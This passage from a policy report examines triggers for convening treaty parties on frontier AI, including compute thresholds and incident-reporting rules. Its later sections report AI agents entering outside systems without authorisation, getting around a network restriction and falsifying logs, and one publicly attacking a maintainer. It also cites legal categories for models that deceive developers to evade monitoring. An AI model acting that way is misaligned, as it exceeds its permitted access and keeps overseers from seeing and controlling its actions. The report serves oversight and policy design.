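The drafters also need a rule for numerical precision, since an H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally. Scher and colleagues convert to 16-bit operations or count the total, whichever gives the higher figure. Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) specifies 32-bit operations.

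Deciding which operations to include is harder. The Commission generally counts all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 pieces of private training text and keeps the best ten, the computing for all 100 counts. Developers may leave out tests of the model, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose abilities they transfer to a smaller one (distillation).

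The exclusion for parent models could leave a large gap in a treaty. Halden could train a parent with 10^26 FLOP, never sell it, and distil it into a product whose count is only 5 × 10^24. A rule that covered only products would miss the parent because it isn't sold and the product because its count is low. The treaty should count the parent as a separate training run, whether or not Halden releases it.

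### Why notice must come before the run

In the earlier Halden example, a session opens up to 43 days after the event. If the event were a training run passing 10^25 FLOP, a developer with 100,000 H100s would reach that threshold on day 3 and could finish a 10^26 FLOP run on day 29, but the parties might not meet until day 46.

Many runs are slower. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, gives a typical length of two to six months, so a session on day 46 would often fall during the run. But a treaty shouldn't depend on developers having too few chips to finish quickly. If the parties want to be sure of meeting before a run ends, the trigger has to apply to a *planned* run.

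Erben and colleagues estimate what a developer knows at each stage of planning:

| Stage | Time before training starts | Quality of the compute estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the infrastructure | 3–12 months | Very uncertain |
| Designing the model | 1–3 months | Still substantially uncertain |
| Small-scale experiments | 2–6 weeks | More reliable, though the method may change |
| Committing the chips | Days to 2 weeks | High confidence |

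The study recommends notification when the developer commits the chips. Elsewhere it places that decision up to four weeks before training, so the dates are approximate. If the developer commits its chips two weeks before training, a session under the 43-day process could open as late as day 29 of training, just as the example run finishes.

The parties could save ten days by dropping the panel's retest, since there is no model to retest. They could also ask for a provisional notice at the design stage. An estimate of "between 8 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26" would be precise enough for a duty to meet that starts at 10^26.

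Early notice would give the parties little to discuss. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that information from this early stage may have limited value for assessing risk. Experts could still ask how the developer will protect the model from theft, which tests it will run during training and what results would make it stop. Those questions suit a consultation better than a meeting of ministers. Erben and colleagues also propose further reports when training ends and when the model is final, and the parties to a treaty could use these to decide whether a full session is needed.

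### The thresholds in laws and draft treaties

Legislators and treaty drafters have chosen very different thresholds, partly because they attach different consequences to them.

| Text | Threshold, in FLOP | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk; notice to the Commission; duties to test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity |
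| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | A public report before release; also a published safety framework if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Broadly similar duties, from 1 January 2027 |
| Scher and colleagues, monitoring | 10^22 | A report, then written approval from US and Chinese inspectors before the run starts |
| Scher and colleagues, prohibition | 10^24, or 10^23 for further training of older models | A ban on the run |
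| Miotti, danger threshold | 10^21 | National regulation of the developer |
| Miotti, moratorium threshold | 10^24 | A ban on developing or using the system |

The EU's rule is the most useful model for a convening trigger. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it, so the duty can begin before training does. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The EU also has a much lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which doesn't indicate danger. Above it, the Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

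Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that enforcement of these duties began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the July amendments, which delayed other parts of the Act, left the existing obligations on general-purpose models in place.

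An EU notice doesn't automatically reach other governments. If the EU joined a treaty, it could agree to forward each notice as an alert, with commercial secrets removed. The treaty would still need its own rule for models that companies keep for internal use, because the Act mainly covers models that developers place on the European market.

The American state laws would help less, since California's main duties at 10^26 operations concern publication and release. President Biden's executive order required developers to report training runs above the same threshold to the federal government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

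The draft treaties mostly use lower thresholds than these laws. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) finds proposed thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. On the example cluster, a run would pass Scher and colleagues' monitoring threshold in about four minutes and reach their prohibition threshold in seven hours. The monitoring threshold would be far too low to trigger a duty to meet. It is part of a permit system, and neither their draft nor Miotti's makes a planned run grounds for convening the parties.

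### How a fixed threshold drifts

Developers keep finding ways to achieve the same capability with less computing. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that needs *C*₀ FLOP today will need

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / *g*^*t*

after *t* years. The table starts from a capability that needs 10^25 FLOP now.

| Yearly improvement | Needed after one year | Needed after three years | Time to fall tenfold |
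|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 15 months |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^19 | 7 months |

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites published estimates that range from the lowest of these rates to the highest. After three years at the highest rate, a single H100 could reach today's capability in about a day and a half. It is hard to believe that this rate could last three years, but the range shows how little agreement there is on the figure a treaty would need.

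Better measurements would be very expensive, because a developer would have to train large models with both the old and new methods to find out how much the new one saves at the frontier. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. That single invention equals about two years' progress at the threefold rate.

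Meanwhile, training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2018 to 2024, according to Erben and colleagues. They projected that between 25 and about 2,000 models would have passed 10^25 FLOP by various dates up to August 2026. Holding a full session for every model would overwhelm a treaty's staff even near the bottom of that range.

Over time, a fixed threshold covers more ordinary models, while dangerous capabilities become possible below it. Lowering the threshold would catch those capabilities but cover even more ordinary models. Erben and colleagues ask whether regulators want to see what is coming or to cover every model with a given capability. For a convening trigger, seeing what is coming seems more important. The parties need to talk when a new scale of training first becomes possible, but not each time another company catches up.

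The threshold for a meeting should generally rise over time. Erben and colleagues recommended that the EU move from 10^25 to 10^26 to focus on a manageable number of models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also proposes a rising threshold, on the grounds that only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, and only once or twice a year. A ban needs a falling threshold, since it must still prevent a dangerous model when that model takes less compute to train. A treaty with both a duty to meet and a ban might therefore have to raise the meeting threshold while lowering the ban threshold.

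Someone also needs authority to make these changes between ordinary sessions. Erben and colleagues suggest two reviews a year, while Miotti's draft provides for one. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a threshold meant to track capability would be wrong by a factor of about 2.4 after six months and six after a year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that the European Commission can update its threshold without full parliamentary approval. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the treaty's technical body make urgent changes immediately, but the changes would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved them.

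### Relative thresholds and effective compute

The parties could instead define the threshold as a multiple of the largest earlier run, so that the threshold would rise without a new negotiation. If the largest runs keep growing about 4.5-fold a year, a trigger at three times the previous record would require a meeting roughly every nine months, and one at ten times roughly every 18 months. As with capability jumps, the starting value should stay fixed between meetings, so each new run should be compared with the largest one the parties have already discussed.

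But developers keep the size of their largest runs secret, so the parties might not know how large the biggest run so far was. Erben and colleagues warn that companies could also time or shape their disclosures to influence such a threshold. For instance, Halden might exaggerate the size of its last run to make the next one look ordinary. A treaty body would have to check the reported sizes of both runs with equal care.

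A treaty could also let only the few largest runs each year trigger a meeting. Erben and colleagues think compute thresholds work best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which keeps the workload predictable. Ranking runs this way is an awkward trigger for a meeting, because a developer can't know whether its run will be among the largest until its rivals have declared theirs. The ranking would be more useful for choosing which developers must file regular reports.

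A third approach, "effective compute", adjusts the count for better methods:

*E* = *C* × *A*

*A* is the efficiency of the training methods compared with an agreed baseline. If Halden doubles its training compute and uses methods that are twice as efficient, its effective compute rises fourfold. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a rule of this kind, which called for a new assessment when a model had four times the effective compute of the last one the company had assessed. The February 2026 rewrite replaced that approach with risk reports at regular intervals.

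Effective compute is the best of these measures in principle, since it is meant to track what the developer gets from its computing. It worked inside one company, which could compare its own models using its own experiments. Treaty parties, however, would have to agree on *A*, and the published estimates differ by a factor of 20 for a single year of progress. Until those estimates are closer, the parties would do better to use ordinary FLOP, because engineers from rival countries could calculate it separately and get roughly the same answer.

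### The case against compute

Training compute has become a less reliable guide to capability. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier, though GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI had put more effort into post-training, the work that follows the initial training on a large body of text. A trigger that required a new record for training compute would probably have missed GPT-5.

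Post-training often includes reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Erben and colleagues report that the developer of DeepSeek-R1 spent about 20% of its training compute on post-training to improve the model's reasoning. Smaller amounts of compute can also matter. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training. A treaty should add the compute used for post-training and fine-tuning to the model's earlier total, but if a developer updates a model continuously, a "run" may have no clear start date.

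A trigger based on training compute can also miss capabilities gained through inference, the computing used to run a finished model. Many models do better on hard tasks if they can reason for longer, and *Beyond Training* (2026) identifies this as a way to reach frontier capabilities without more training compute. Halden's 200-billion-parameter model needs roughly 4 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes. If Halden let it write ten million tokens on one task, it would use about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute used in the training run. The model might then succeed at a task it had failed in a shorter attempt, but its training count would stay the same.

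The researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Erben and colleagues accept that compute thresholds would become ineffective if developers mostly kept improving old models with little additional compute, but in 2025 they saw no sign of this. It is hard to check whether that is still true, because there appear to be no public estimates of training compute for closed 2026 models, including Astra.

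Defenders of compute thresholds reply that nothing better is available before a model exists. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training according to the capabilities of the finished system, but nobody can confidently predict those in advance. Scholefield and colleagues report that two alternatives, training data and model architecture, are hard to quantify, and that a third, the number of parameters, is harder to monitor than compute. A developer's budget or chip orders would also give early notice, but they are mostly less direct measures of compute.

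This reply is convincing for an alert or a consultation, but much less so for a ban. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes that compute should not be used alone and may work best as a cheap initial filter. In a treaty, a large planned run could mark a model for early testing, and the capability thresholds would still apply to models that needed less compute.

### Who could verify a declared run

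The developer's own government could make the first check by asking for both calculations. Suppose Halden declares 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP based on its model's parameters and training tokens, but its records show 100,000 H100s training for 30 days at 40% utilisation. The hardware formula gives just over 10^26, more than four times the declared amount, and Halden would have to explain the difference. Erben and colleagues recommend this kind of dual reporting.

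If Halden rented its chips, the cloud provider could confirm the hardware figures from its records of customer use, though it might need new legal authority to share them. If a developer owns its data centre, no outside party has such records. Inspectors would then need access to the site's logs and perhaps to the training code, which governments are most likely to object to. With genuine logs, inspectors could probably distinguish a run of 2 × 10^25 from one of 10^26. With a permitted error of 30%, they could not tell whether a run was slightly above or below a threshold.

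Test results offer a weaker check. If a model performs far better than others with the same declared compute, its developer may have underreported the run or found a better method. Erben and colleagues would treat such a result as a reason to investigate. They also recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, who could reveal a false declaration even when the paperwork is consistent.

Other parties would find it much harder to detect an undeclared run. They can identify many large data centres from public records, power use and satellite images, but these sources don't show what the chips are doing. In 90 days, the example cluster could complete three runs of 10^26 FLOP or spend the whole time serving customers. Erben and colleagues think comprehensive verification is probably not feasible without new legal frameworks or international agreements.

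Scher and colleagues propose the strictest solution, which would require every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility where inspectors have continuing physical access. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a hidden cluster below the limit could do little by itself. A developer might still combine many small clusters, and Barnett warns that better techniques for distributed training could make this practical. He also notes that states may refuse to open military data centres, where even a compliant government would struggle to prove its compliance.

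For a duty to meet, the parties could start with less intrusive checks: dual estimates, a register of large clusters and protection for whistleblowers. These would give reasonable confidence about the size of an honestly declared run and some chance of exposing a false declaration. A government determined to hide a run could probably still do so, at least until the run was finished.

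## Triggers based on serious incidents and near-misses

A trigger based on incidents will usually be late, because an incident happens only after a model has done something, whereas a compute trigger can apply before the model exists. But incidents provide concrete evidence. If a hospital finds an AI agent inside its network, the parties don't have to agree on how capable the agent is or how much compute was used to train it. Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have already defined which incidents developers must report, and a treaty could borrow their definitions. However, most of those definitions require somebody to have been hurt, so they are a poor fit for the AI incidents of 2026.

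### What developers must already report

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its results. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, from Article 3(49), which covers any incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
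- serious harm to property or the environment

Rights infringements are a partial exception to the rule that damage must have occurred, since a company can infringe a person's rights without injuring anyone.

Reporting deadlines under the EU AI Act depend on the kind of AI. *Article 73* gives providers of "high-risk" systems, meaning those used in sensitive areas such as medical devices, 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it. They have ten days if someone has died and two if the incident has disrupted critical infrastructure. The European Commission (2025) left the most capable general-purpose models out of its draft guidance on this article because their developers have a separate duty under Article 55. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*), but the article doesn't set a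 number of days.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets deadlines of two to 15 days for reporting serious incidents. It is part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the EU AI Act.

*California SB 53* (2025) uses a different term, "critical safety incident", and gives developers 15 days from discovery to report one. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same four categories of incident but allows 72 hours. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect in January 2027.

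| Text | Reportable event | Must harm have occurred? | First report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of model weights | A breach, but no further damage | 5 days |
| EU code | Death | Yes | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental rights | Yes, apart from some infringements | 15 days |
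| California, New York | Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft | Yes, death or bodily injury | 15 days; 72 hours |
| California, New York | Harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised | Yes | 15 days; 72 hours |
| California, New York | Loss of control of a model | Yes, death or bodily injury | 15 days; 72 hours |
| California, New York | A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring | No, but it must show a materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days; 72 hours |

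Both American laws define a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded control. Help with a weapon counts regardless of the recipient's expertise.

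Suppose Halden's staff find on a Monday that thieves have copied its model's weights, but nobody has been hurt. In California and New York, the theft alone is not reportable. Under the EU code, Halden would have until Saturday to report it. But Halden could argue that the Act's definition prevails over any competing reading of the code, and that a theft is not a serious incident until it leads to one of the four outcomes. Halden would probably have no way of seeing what the thieves did with the model.

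The deadlines also start at different moments. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so a slow investigation can delay them. New York's 72 hours begin when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The EU code's deadlines begin when the developer learns that its model was involved, or suspects so "with reasonable likelihood". A treaty should copy the New York or EU wording, because the developer controls the pace of its own investigation. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both American laws require the developer to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

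A treaty would have to oblige each party to forward these reports, as with the EU's notices of large training runs. California's emergency office may pass them to the federal government, and New York's regulator may pass them to other government bodies at its discretion.

### Eight questions and three outcomes

An incident reported to one regulator does not necessarily justify a meeting of dozens of governments. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for deciding which incidents need an international response. They collected 27 possible considerations from AI law and from the rules for health, finance, aviation and other fields, then reduced them to eight criteria that an assessor applies in order.

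1. **AI causation.** Was AI a causal factor, and how confident is the assessor? If it wasn't, the assessor discards the incident.
2. **Scope.** Do existing rules exclude the incident, for example because it is military? If so, the assessor discards it.
3. **Immediate escalation.** Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did the developer lose control of it? Any of these is enough to escalate, even if no harm is confirmed.
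4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with others in a set period? If so, the assessor judges them together.
5. **Harm.** What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale?
6. **Spread.** Does containing the incident require countries to coordinate?
7. **Irreversibility.** Does permanent damage in one country affect others? The assessor considers whether people can contain the incident, regain control, repair the technical systems and undo the effects on society.
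8. **Near-miss.** Did a narrowly averted incident reveal a failure that could affect other systems or countries?

An incident that meets the third criterion, or causes severe harm that spreads across borders, is classed as "escalate", which requires international coordination. Near-misses and less severe incidents that matter to other countries are classed as "alert", which calls for sharing information or offering help. Incidents that need no international response are classed as "discard". In a treaty, "escalate" could lead to a consultation or an extraordinary session, and "alert" to a notice.

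Gomez and colleagues chose not to include intent in their criteria. Assessors rarely know it in the first days, and the World Health Organization's rules apply to an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. Leaving out intent also fits the lesson Wilkinson and colleagues drew from COVID-19, that arguments over blame can prevent cooperation. However, the first criterion still requires the assessor to answer a question about cause, and an incident must meet that criterion before the assessor considers immediate escalation.

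### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten cases, asking at which step each would have triggered a response and on what evidence. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored cyber-espionage using an Anthropic coding tool | Escalate |
| Mass creation of sexualised deepfakes without consent | Escalate |
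| Exposed database on a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate |
| Coding agent publicly attacks a software maintainer who rejected its work | Alert |
| Alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard |
| Military use of AI to select targets | Discard |
| Developer's alleged failure to report a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate |
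| Disinformation planted in AI training data | Escalate |

The ricin case is the most troubling of the three discarded cases. Indian authorities said they had disrupted a plot, but nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and the accused already knew some toxicology. Discarding the case was correct if AI played no part, but if it did, the procedure discarded a biological or chemical weapons case at the first step, before reaching the rule written for such cases.

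A treaty could avoid this by using different standards of proof for different consequences. A reasonable suspicion that AI helped with such a weapon should be enough for an alert, since a mistaken alert does little harm. An extraordinary session could wait until the determination panel thinks AI involvement is likely. The EU code already uses "reasonable likelihood" for reports, and the confidence levels in the first criterion would make a similar rule easy to add.

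Two of the five escalations, the deepfakes and the psychological harm, are less secure than they appear in the table. They escalated because Gomez and colleagues assessed each as a group of related events. Yet they report that neither reached level 4 in any category based on the scale's numerical descriptions. Each scored level 3 in several categories, and the scale has no rule for adding these up. The decision to escalate therefore seems to depend on the assessors' view that the combined harm was severe, and another team could reasonably have chosen "alert".

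The third criterion also leaves room for disagreement. The table of cases lists the coding agent under loss of control, a ground for immediate escalation, but the case results only in an alert. That is sensible, since the agent only embarrassed one programmer. But it also shows that a treaty that listed "loss of control" without defining it would leave its panel to decide how much control a developer must lose to justify escalation.

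### What ten cases can't show

The test was useful for finding gaps in the procedure, but it can't show how often the procedure would be right, because there was no independent answer to compare the results with. The team that wrote the criteria also chose the cases and classified them. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might judge differently, and recommend exercises involving people from several kinds of organisation.

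If outside experts had agreed with all ten classifications, that would still have been weak evidence. Even if the cases were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would run from zero to about 31%. The sample is also far from random, because most of the cases had already attracted public attention, and the Russian influence campaigns and the planted disinformation share an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures.

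For the same reason, the five escalations out of ten can't be used to estimate how many meetings a treaty would require each year. That would require applying the criteria to a long run of ordinary reports, most of them probably minor. It would be better to have several teams from different countries independently assess the same few hundred reports. If the Chinese and American teams disagreed on a third of the cases, the drafters would know that they needed clearer wording before signing.

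### Why reporting rules miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues identify four features of existing rules that cause incidents to go undetected. The most relevant to a convening trigger is that the rules require confirmed harm. A developer may see its model give someone help with a weapon but never learn what that person did next, while a hospital may see the resulting poisonings without knowing that AI was involved. Neither would have all the evidence needed to report the incident under such a rule.

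In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado would allow escalation before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the risk and its results. They suggest mapping who can observe each stage of an incident before choosing the trigger. For stolen model weights, this mapping would lead to a trigger based on the theft itself.

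The gap in California is slightly wider than the paper suggests. The paper quotes a definition from the law's whistleblower protections, under which a theft of weights counts if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The definition for developers' reports covers only death and bodily injury, so even a theft that led to expensive property damage would not count unless the damage was large enough to fall under the catastrophic-risk category.

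The rules are also weak because they generally assess one incident at a time. At its peak, the chatbot Grok's image generator produced about 6,700 sexualised images of people an hour without their consent. Each image might score level 2 or 3 for severity, but Gomez and colleagues put their combined severity at level 4 or 5. EU financial law handles this better, because banks must add together computer failures that have the same root cause.

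Some thresholds are also too vague to apply easily or too high to include some serious harms. Even with 15 days to report, a developer would struggle to work out whether an incident has infringed any of the EU laws that protect fundamental rights. California's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage are clear, but a breach that causes documented psychological harm to 10,000 people would fall below them. The EU's rules for banks use lower thresholds, including 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and losses of €100,000. A treaty's thresholds would have to be higher, since governments don't need to meet over every €100,000 loss, but they could also cover several kinds of damage.

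The last problem is that some harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If a trigger counted this as an incident, it would always be met, but excluding it would leave out a serious problem. Scheduled conferences are well suited to ongoing problems like this one. An extraordinary session makes sense only if the numbers suddenly change.

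### AI agents in other people's systems

No binding AI framework required developers to report near-misses when Gomez and colleagues surveyed the rules in April 2026. The EU code defines a near-miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Under the code, developers should include near-miss data in a serious incident report when the two seem connected, but there is no such report if no serious incident has occurred.

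In several examples from the following months, an AI agent entered or tried to reach a system outside the area its developer had authorised. In the table, "by" marks the latest date on which the developer or the public could have learned of the event.

| Event | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the affected government or the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models enter the systems of three organisations | From April | By 30 July | By 30 July |
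| Google agent enters an outside system during a test | May | By September | By September |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 10 September | 10 September |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July |
| OpenAI agents probe US government websites | Summer | By 25 September | By 25 September |
| OpenAI agent in training reaches an outside chatbot | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September |

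The Australian government learned of the breach of its health-insurance portal 84 days after it happened. If the 43-day process in the Halden example had started on the day of the breach, the parties would have met by 31 July, nearly six weeks before Australia learned of it. Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July came at least 91 days after the earliest of its three incidents, and Google's confirmation came three to five months after its test.

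Such a delay may occur because a developer knows about an incident and keeps quiet, which a reporting deadline can address. It may also occur because the developer has not noticed the incident, and then a deadline that starts at discovery does not help. To catch these incidents sooner, treaty parties would need domestic rules that require developers to monitor what their agents do outside the test environment, keep the logs, and search them again whenever a similar incident comes to light elsewhere. Each report should give the dates of the event and its discovery, so that the parties can tell whether the developer was slow to notice the incident or slow to report it.

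The Hugging Face case shows why victims also need a way to start the process. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. Under the EU code, the five-day reporting deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach would have run from 20 to 25 July. A government acting on the victim's report could have sent an alert on 16 July, describing an intrusion of unknown origin. California and New York already plan for members of the public to report critical safety incidents, and a treaty could give the same right to anyone whose systems an agent has entered.

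The American definitions may well not have covered the break-in. Nobody died or was injured, and there was no sign of $1 billion in damage. The agents did falsify logs, which might count as deceiving the developer, but a lawyer could argue that they were deceiving Hugging Face rather than the developer, or that the episode did not materially increase a catastrophic risk. The third criterion of Gomez and colleagues, by contrast, would probably have applied, since OpenAI took a week to establish that hundreds of its agents had been attacking another company.

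Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped the run. OpenAI published its report within five days, much faster than the earlier disclosures. In October, outside investigators exposed the activity of the agents linked to Tencent, so the public again learned of an incident without relying on the developer to disclose it.

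These dates give some reason to think reporting improved over the summer, but they cover only incidents that someone eventually disclosed. An agent that entered a system in August without anyone noticing would not be in the table.

### Events that happen during testing

Many of the 2026 incidents happened while developers were testing their models. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic attributed its three breaches to evaluations it had set up incorrectly, and Google's incident also happened in a test. A treaty that excluded all testing would therefore not have covered most of the year's best-documented near-misses.

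There is still a good argument for excluding some behaviour found in testing. Testers are supposed to provoke dangerous behaviour, and a government institute might stop looking for it if every discovery obliged ministers to meet. California and New York draw the exclusion narrowly, so that it covers deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it but not other misbehaviour that occurs during a test.

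The UK AI Security Institute's experiment in July 2026 falls between a simulation and an accident. The institute gave agents access to the live internet and recorded 19 actions that the testers had not authorised, in 10 of 122 runs (8%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 15%). Such actions could range from a trivial visit to a website to a serious intrusion, so the count alone does not show how dangerous the agents were.

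The parties could separate the cases by whose system the agent affected. An attack on a simulated network is a capability or behaviour test and belongs under the rules for evaluations. Entry into a real system without the owner's consent should count as an incident, even if a tester was watching, because the owner has the same problem either way. Under this rule, the institute would have to sort the 19 actions in the British experiment individually, and perhaps none of them would justify an alert.

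An institute could repeat the experiment that produced the 8% figure with each new model and compare the rates. This would be more consistent than counting the incidents companies disclose. A reliable comparison would need many more than 122 runs per model, because with that number even a fall from 8% to 4% could easily be due to chance.

### When near-misses are common

Between 16 July and the end of September, at least ten events came to light in which agents entered or probed outside systems, which is about one event every eight days. If each had required its own session within 43 days, the treaty's secretariat would have been preparing five or six sessions at a time. Many more events probably went unreported. If the rate in the British experiment held, a developer that ran 1,000 similar tasks would expect unsanctioned actions in about 80.

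The earlier formula for when to meet still applies, but each additional meeting about the same problem brings less benefit. If the parties have just met about badly isolated test environments, meeting about them again two weeks later will prevent little further harm. A different kind of failure may still deserve a meeting, so the treaty needs a way to distinguish repeated failures from new kinds.

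Gomez and colleagues suggest grouping incidents by root cause and giving each group a single assessment. The cause may be technical, such as a fault in shared software, a capability that several models have, or the context in which people use them. Anthropic's three breaches and the attack on Hugging Face could form one group, because in each case agents under test reached systems they should not have been able to access. One session on how developers isolate their tests would have been more useful than four on the individual break-ins.

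A treaty might, for example, require an alert for each near-miss and a meeting when three near-misses with a shared cause, involving at least two developers, come to light within 90 days. Requiring two developers would distinguish an industry-wide weakness from one company's carelessness, which its own government can deal with. But a single developer could then have ten similar near-misses without triggering a meeting, so there should be a higher limit for one company, perhaps five.

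The 90-day window should start when an incident is disclosed. The government learned of the Australian breach 84 days after it happened, so a window starting on the date of the breach would have closed six days later. Such a window would also let developers keep incidents out of a group by reporting them late.

Root causes take time to establish, however. The EU code does not require a root-cause analysis in the first report, and the final report can come as late as 60 days after the developer has resolved the incident. The panel would need to form provisional groups from facts available at once, such as whether the agent was under test and whether it entered someone else's system. It could split the groups later if the causes turned out to be different. Broad groups will produce some unnecessary meetings, but they would make it harder for each developer to argue that its accident was unique.

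Grouping also requires information from several companies. Gomez and Machado point out that this depends on shared definitions and data-sharing agreements, and that some patterns don't appear in any developer's data. Intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors found the Russian influence campaigns. The treaty's panel should be able to use such sources, especially when the developers involved are in countries that don't trust one another.

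The other way to handle frequent near-misses is to count them and react when the number is abnormal. Banks, for example, expect some fraud losses every month and investigate when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, Gomez and colleagues would look for an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of harm.

Suppose the parties expect four near-misses of a certain kind each quarter. If the incidents are independent, the number in a quarter follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of exactly *k* is

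P(*k*) = λ^*k* × e^(−λ) / *k*!

where λ is the expected number and *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*. The table shows how often different thresholds would be met in a single quarter.

| Near-misses needed | True rate still 4 | True rate doubles to 8 | True rate triples to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 21% | 81% | 98% |
| 8 | 5% | 55% | 91% |
| 10 | 1% | 28% | 76% |

A threshold of six would cause nearly one false alarm a year, which seems acceptable for a consultation between experts. A threshold of eight might be better for a full session. It would cause a false alarm about once in five years and still detect a tripled rate nine times in ten, though it would miss a doubled rate in almost half of quarters.

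Real incidents will not follow the formula exactly. Anthropic's three breaches were probably not independent, and incidents that arrive in batches will cause more false alarms than the table shows. The panel can reduce these false alarms by counting incidents at the same developer as one if they share an immediate cause.

A bigger obstacle is that nobody knows the normal rate of incidents. Gomez and colleagues warn that too few have been recorded to establish a reliable baseline, and that private developers own most of the data. The count will also rise when a new law forces more companies to report, even though the world has not become more dangerous. It will rise too when companies run more agents, which may increase the danger even if each agent is as well controlled as before, because more agents have a chance to cause harm. The reports should therefore include the number of runs or hours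 of use, so that the panel can calculate both the total number of incidents and the rate per run or hour.

As with capability jumps, the parties should keep the baseline fixed between meetings, so that a steady rise doesn't come to look normal. They could also set a maximum rate that requires a meeting, however slowly the rate has risen. Until there is enough data to set either number, grouping by cause is more practical because it can work with three or four reports.

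Any rule that counts reports gives developers a reason to send fewer. Aviation authorities investigate near-misses under a no-blame principle, and the EU code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A treaty could go a little further by making concealment more likely than honest reporting to trigger a meeting. A near-miss that the developer reported on time would lead only to an alert, unless it was part of a cluster or an abnormal rise in near-misses. If the developer knew about a near-miss but missed the reporting deadline, and a victim or another government exposed it first, that alone would require a consultation.

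## Wording a trigger when the science is disputed

Investigators can examine server logs after a near-miss, but qualified experts may look at the same evidence and disagree about whether a model could help design a weapon or whether AI has doubled the pace of research. If a trigger is worded so that experts must settle the dispute first, the parties may never meet.
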